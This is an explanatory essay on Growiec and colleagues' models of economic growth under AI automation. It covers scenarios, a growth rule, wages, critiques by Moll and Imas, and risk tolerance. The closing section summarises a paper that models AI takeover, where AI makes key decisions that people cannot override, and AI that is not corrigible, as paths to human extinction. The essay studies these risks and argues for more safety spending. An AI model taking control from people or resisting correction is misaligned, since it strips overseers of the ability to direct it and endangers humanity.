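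Growiec and colleagues distinguish between partial and full automation of the whole economy. Automation is partial as long as at least one essential task needs human cognitive work, and full when none does. Full automation is a demanding standard because the essential tasks include managing firms, making strategic decisions and inventing new technologies. The American economy of 1968–2019 was partially automated, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.36 between people and digital software.

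### How the bottleneck moves

In the formula for software, A(hN + ψχK), human thought grows with the population and digital software grows with compute. Under full automation the two are substitutes, so almost all software becomes digital as compute accumulates. Each new computer then adds to hardware and also runs the code that directs it. In an industrial economy, by contrast, extra machines are worth less and less because there aren't enough people to direct them.

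Even under full automation, hardware becomes scarce because knowledge multiplies software but not hardware. As software grows relative to hardware, output per unit of hardware approaches a ceiling, and the economy can then grow only by building more hardware. The bottleneck moves from human cognitive work to compute. Better AI makes fast growth possible, but its long-run pace depends on how quickly the economy can build computers and robots.

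Growiec and colleagues set out four scenarios. Two depend on knowledge spillovers, the effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones.

| Scenario | Full automation possible? | Further assumption | Bottleneck | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular stagnation | No | Negative spillovers | Human cognitive work | Keeps slowing, but never stops |
| Balanced growth | No | Zero or positive spillovers | Human cognitive work | 2–3% a year, or slightly more |
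| Accelerated growth | Yes | No new kind of hardware | Compute | 20–30% a year |
| Technological singularity | Yes | A new kind of programmable hardware | The new hardware | Perhaps another tenfold rise, or more |

Growiec and colleagues take accelerating growth as their baseline, and Growiec still used it in slides from February 2026. The model can't establish that full automation is possible, so they rely on outside arguments for that, including a survey of AI researchers.

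### The long-run growth rule

Under full automation, Growiec's rule for long-run growth is

g = sαa − δ

Here g is the growth rate of output, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and α (alpha) is the amount of hardware that one unit of capital provides. The letter a stands for output per unit of hardware when software is unlimited, and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year. One unit of capital produces αa of output, of which people invest sαa in new capital, while δ of the old unit wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate sαa − δ, and output grows at the same rate. The rule does not include population or new ideas.

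Suppose, purely for illustration, that people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and output is a third of the capital stock. Growth is then 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3%. In an industrial economy, saving alone couldn't sustain that rate, because output per unit of capital would fall as machines outnumbered the people who direct them. Full automation prevents this fall and lets output per unit of capital rise to its ceiling.

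The height of the ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software. The figures here use Growiec and colleagues' other parameters for the United States and assume that human physical labor is a negligible part of hardware. If the elasticity is 0.6, output per unit of capital can rise 1.9 times, and growth is then about 11% a year. At their own figure of 0.83, output per unit of capital can rise about 33 times, and growth is an absurd 270% a year.

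In this example, growth reaches 20–30% only if the elasticity is between about 0.67 and 0.71. A tenfold acceleration is therefore possible in the model, but nobody has measured the elasticity nearly that precisely. Growth also depends on saving. At an elasticity of 0.6, raising the saving rate from 25% to 40% lifts growth from 11% to 20%.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Growiec and colleagues base the tenfold acceleration on their expectation that output growth will catch up with compute growth, which they put at 20–30% a year, rather than on the rule.

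They cite Hilbert and López for that range, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the pair's estimates of annual growth as 58% for general-purpose computing capacity, 28% for telecommunication and 23% for stored information. The lower range fits communication and storage. If output grew as fast as computing capacity, its growth rate would rise about twentyfold.

A more serious difficulty is that compute grew this fast while it was a small part of the economy. Firms could shift spending to it from other things, and each dollar bought more computing every year. Once computers and robots make up most of the capital stock, spending on them can't keep growing faster than output. Compute can then grow 25% a year only if saving and output per unit of capital are high enough, or if chips keep improving, which the growth rule doesn't account for. The past growth of compute is therefore weak evidence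 of how fast an economy made up mostly of compute would grow. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner allow for growth from 5% to 40%.

Hardware-augmenting technical change would remove the limit by raising α. Starting from 11% growth in the example, doubling α raises growth to about 26%, and a second doubling raises it to about 58%. Faster growth also funds more research, which raises α again, so growth becomes explosive if such progress never ends. Growiec rules out endless progress on physical grounds, but in the example even two doublings greatly increase growth.

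### Automating research instead of production

Growiec and Prettner report that fully automating either production or research is enough for a tenfold acceleration in growth. If AI can do all of production, compute can accumulate without any new ideas, so human research doesn't need to speed up. If AI can do all the research but production still needs people, some output is invested in compute, compute produces ideas, and the ideas make the same workers more productive. The number of human researchers then no longer limits growth.

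Growiec and colleagues use almost the same formula for research as for production:

Ȧ = Φ(ζN + K, A^φ(hN + ψχK))

Ȧ is the knowledge that research adds each year, and Φ is a function that combines hardware and software as F does. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps research. At φ = 1, existing knowledge helps research as much as it helps production, which Growiec and colleagues call zero spillovers. Spillovers are positive when φ is above 1 and negative when it is below 1.

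The K in this formula matters even when research still needs people. If laboratories had no machines, the only hardware in research would be human muscle. With a constant population, the yearly flow of ideas would then reach a ceiling, and the stock of knowledge would grow by an ever smaller percentage. Microscopes and computers remove this ceiling. Growth can then stay steady without more researchers if φ is at least 1. If φ is lower, the human contribution to research falls behind and growth slows.

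The 2024 paper and Growiec's earlier theoretical work define φ differently, so "φ below 1" is not the same assumption in both. Their conditions for stagnation therefore can't be compared directly, although they seem to contradict each other. In the earlier work, stagnation also requires research without machines, while in the 2024 paper growth can fade even though research uses machines in every scenario. Neither theory produces the 2–3% growth in the balanced-growth scenario. The theory implies only that growth can be steady, and Growiec and colleagues take the number from the historical record.

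### Wages and labor's share of income

Under full automation, employers hire people only when people cost less than AI. If people and AI are perfect substitutes and markets are competitive, Growiec and colleagues expect wages to stay constant while output grows rapidly. If the two are imperfect substitutes, wages could rise, but more slowly than output. In both cases, labor's share of income falls towards zero. For example, if wages and employment stay constant while output grows 25% a year, labor's share falls from 60% to about 6% in ten years.

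The formula suggests a worse outcome for people who think for a living. As software becomes abundant, its price falls, and the pay for human thought falls to match. Physical labor holds its value better because it substitutes for hardware, which is scarce. In the long run, the constant part of the wage is what a worker can earn from physical labor.

Most income would go to the owners of compute. Growiec and colleagues suggest that governments could redistribute this income, or that more people could own compute. They don't predict how many people would be out of work, because that depends on how many would accept low pay. Some might work for almost any wage if they had another source of income.

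### Fast growth within fifteen years?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) are "extremely bullish on AI" but doubtful about its effect on GDP. For the next 10–15 years, they consider growth of 4–5% in advanced economies a more reasonable baseline and growth above 10% "extremely unlikely". They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast, but they have still bet money that US GDP per person will grow less than 15% in every year through 2033.

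Moll and Imas recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, and growth of 16.6% multiplies it by ten. Growiec's 20–30% would multiply output by 15 to 51 over the same period.

They agree with Growiec that explosive growth is possible in theory, and for much the same reason: automation can stop labor from being a bottleneck. In practice, they argue, five assumptions would all have to hold:

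- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology grows explosively.

Much of this is compatible with Growiec's model, which gives a long-run limit but no date. Growth could stay at 4–5% until 2041 and still reach 25% later. Growiec wrote in 2024 that transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, would most likely arrive in one to four decades, so many years of slow growth could come first. His model also doesn't need the last assumption on the list, because automating production is enough.

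The second assumption is a bigger problem for Growiec because it concerns the limit as well as the timing. If people always want some things from other people, such as live music or care in old age, human work remains essential and automation remains partial. As automated goods become cheap, spending shifts to what only people can provide. Growiec's formula has a single kind of output, so it can't represent that shift. Moll and Imas also mention scarce physical inputs, which he assumes away.

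Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take a position between the two in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments that Growiec and colleagues cite. They consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence isn't warranted. This conclusion seems about right and is more cautious than treating acceleration as the baseline.

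### Faster growth or extinction

Growiec no longer treats faster growth as plainly good. In his February 2026 slides, he says he used to study growth in the spirit of "the more, the better" and now also studies the risk of human extinction. His 2024 paper on existential risk describes transformative AI as a filter, after which civilization will either grow much faster or vanish. Growiec and colleagues call the hardware–software model too simplified to determine which will happen.

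*The Economics of p(doom)*, which has since appeared in the journal Economic Modelling, connects the risk to the growth forecast. Political, military and managerial decisions are essential tasks too, so automation is only partial if people keep making them. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a tenfold acceleration requires an AI takeover, in which AI makes the key decisions and people can't interfere. This is arguable, because owners who set broad aims once a year and leave the rest to machines might hold back growth very little for a long time.

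They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it can't adapt its goals properly as circumstances change. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

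p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four probabilities is one half, p(doom) is about 19%, though Growiec and Prettner don't claim to know the real values. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The planner compares total human well-being over time in a safe world that grows 1.75% a year with well-being in a risky one that grows much faster.

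In the main case, AI raises growth to 30%, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and risk aversion is 1.5 on a standard scale. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner accepts AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left. If the risk keeps rising with consumption, the planner never accepts AI.

The tolerance is so low because, at this level of risk aversion, well-being has an upper limit. People who are already well off gain little from becoming vastly richer, and they lose everything if they die. With risk aversion of 1, well-being has no upper limit, and the planner would accept an immediate risk of about 45%.

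The 0.28% also depends on how well off people are today. The published figures imply that Growiec and Prettner set current consumption at about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which seems far too high. With a ratio of 100, the same calculation gives a tolerable risk of about 6%. That is more than twenty times their figure, though still below the 10–25% they quote from the heads of leading AI companies.

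Growiec and Prettner's argument for spending more on safety depends less on the chosen parameters. Even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With the lower ratio of 100, the figure is still about 77%. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, and that with realistic risk aversion a planner would probably avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. In September 2026, Growiec published a story called *Living in 2040: What Success Looks Like*, set in a future without superintelligence.
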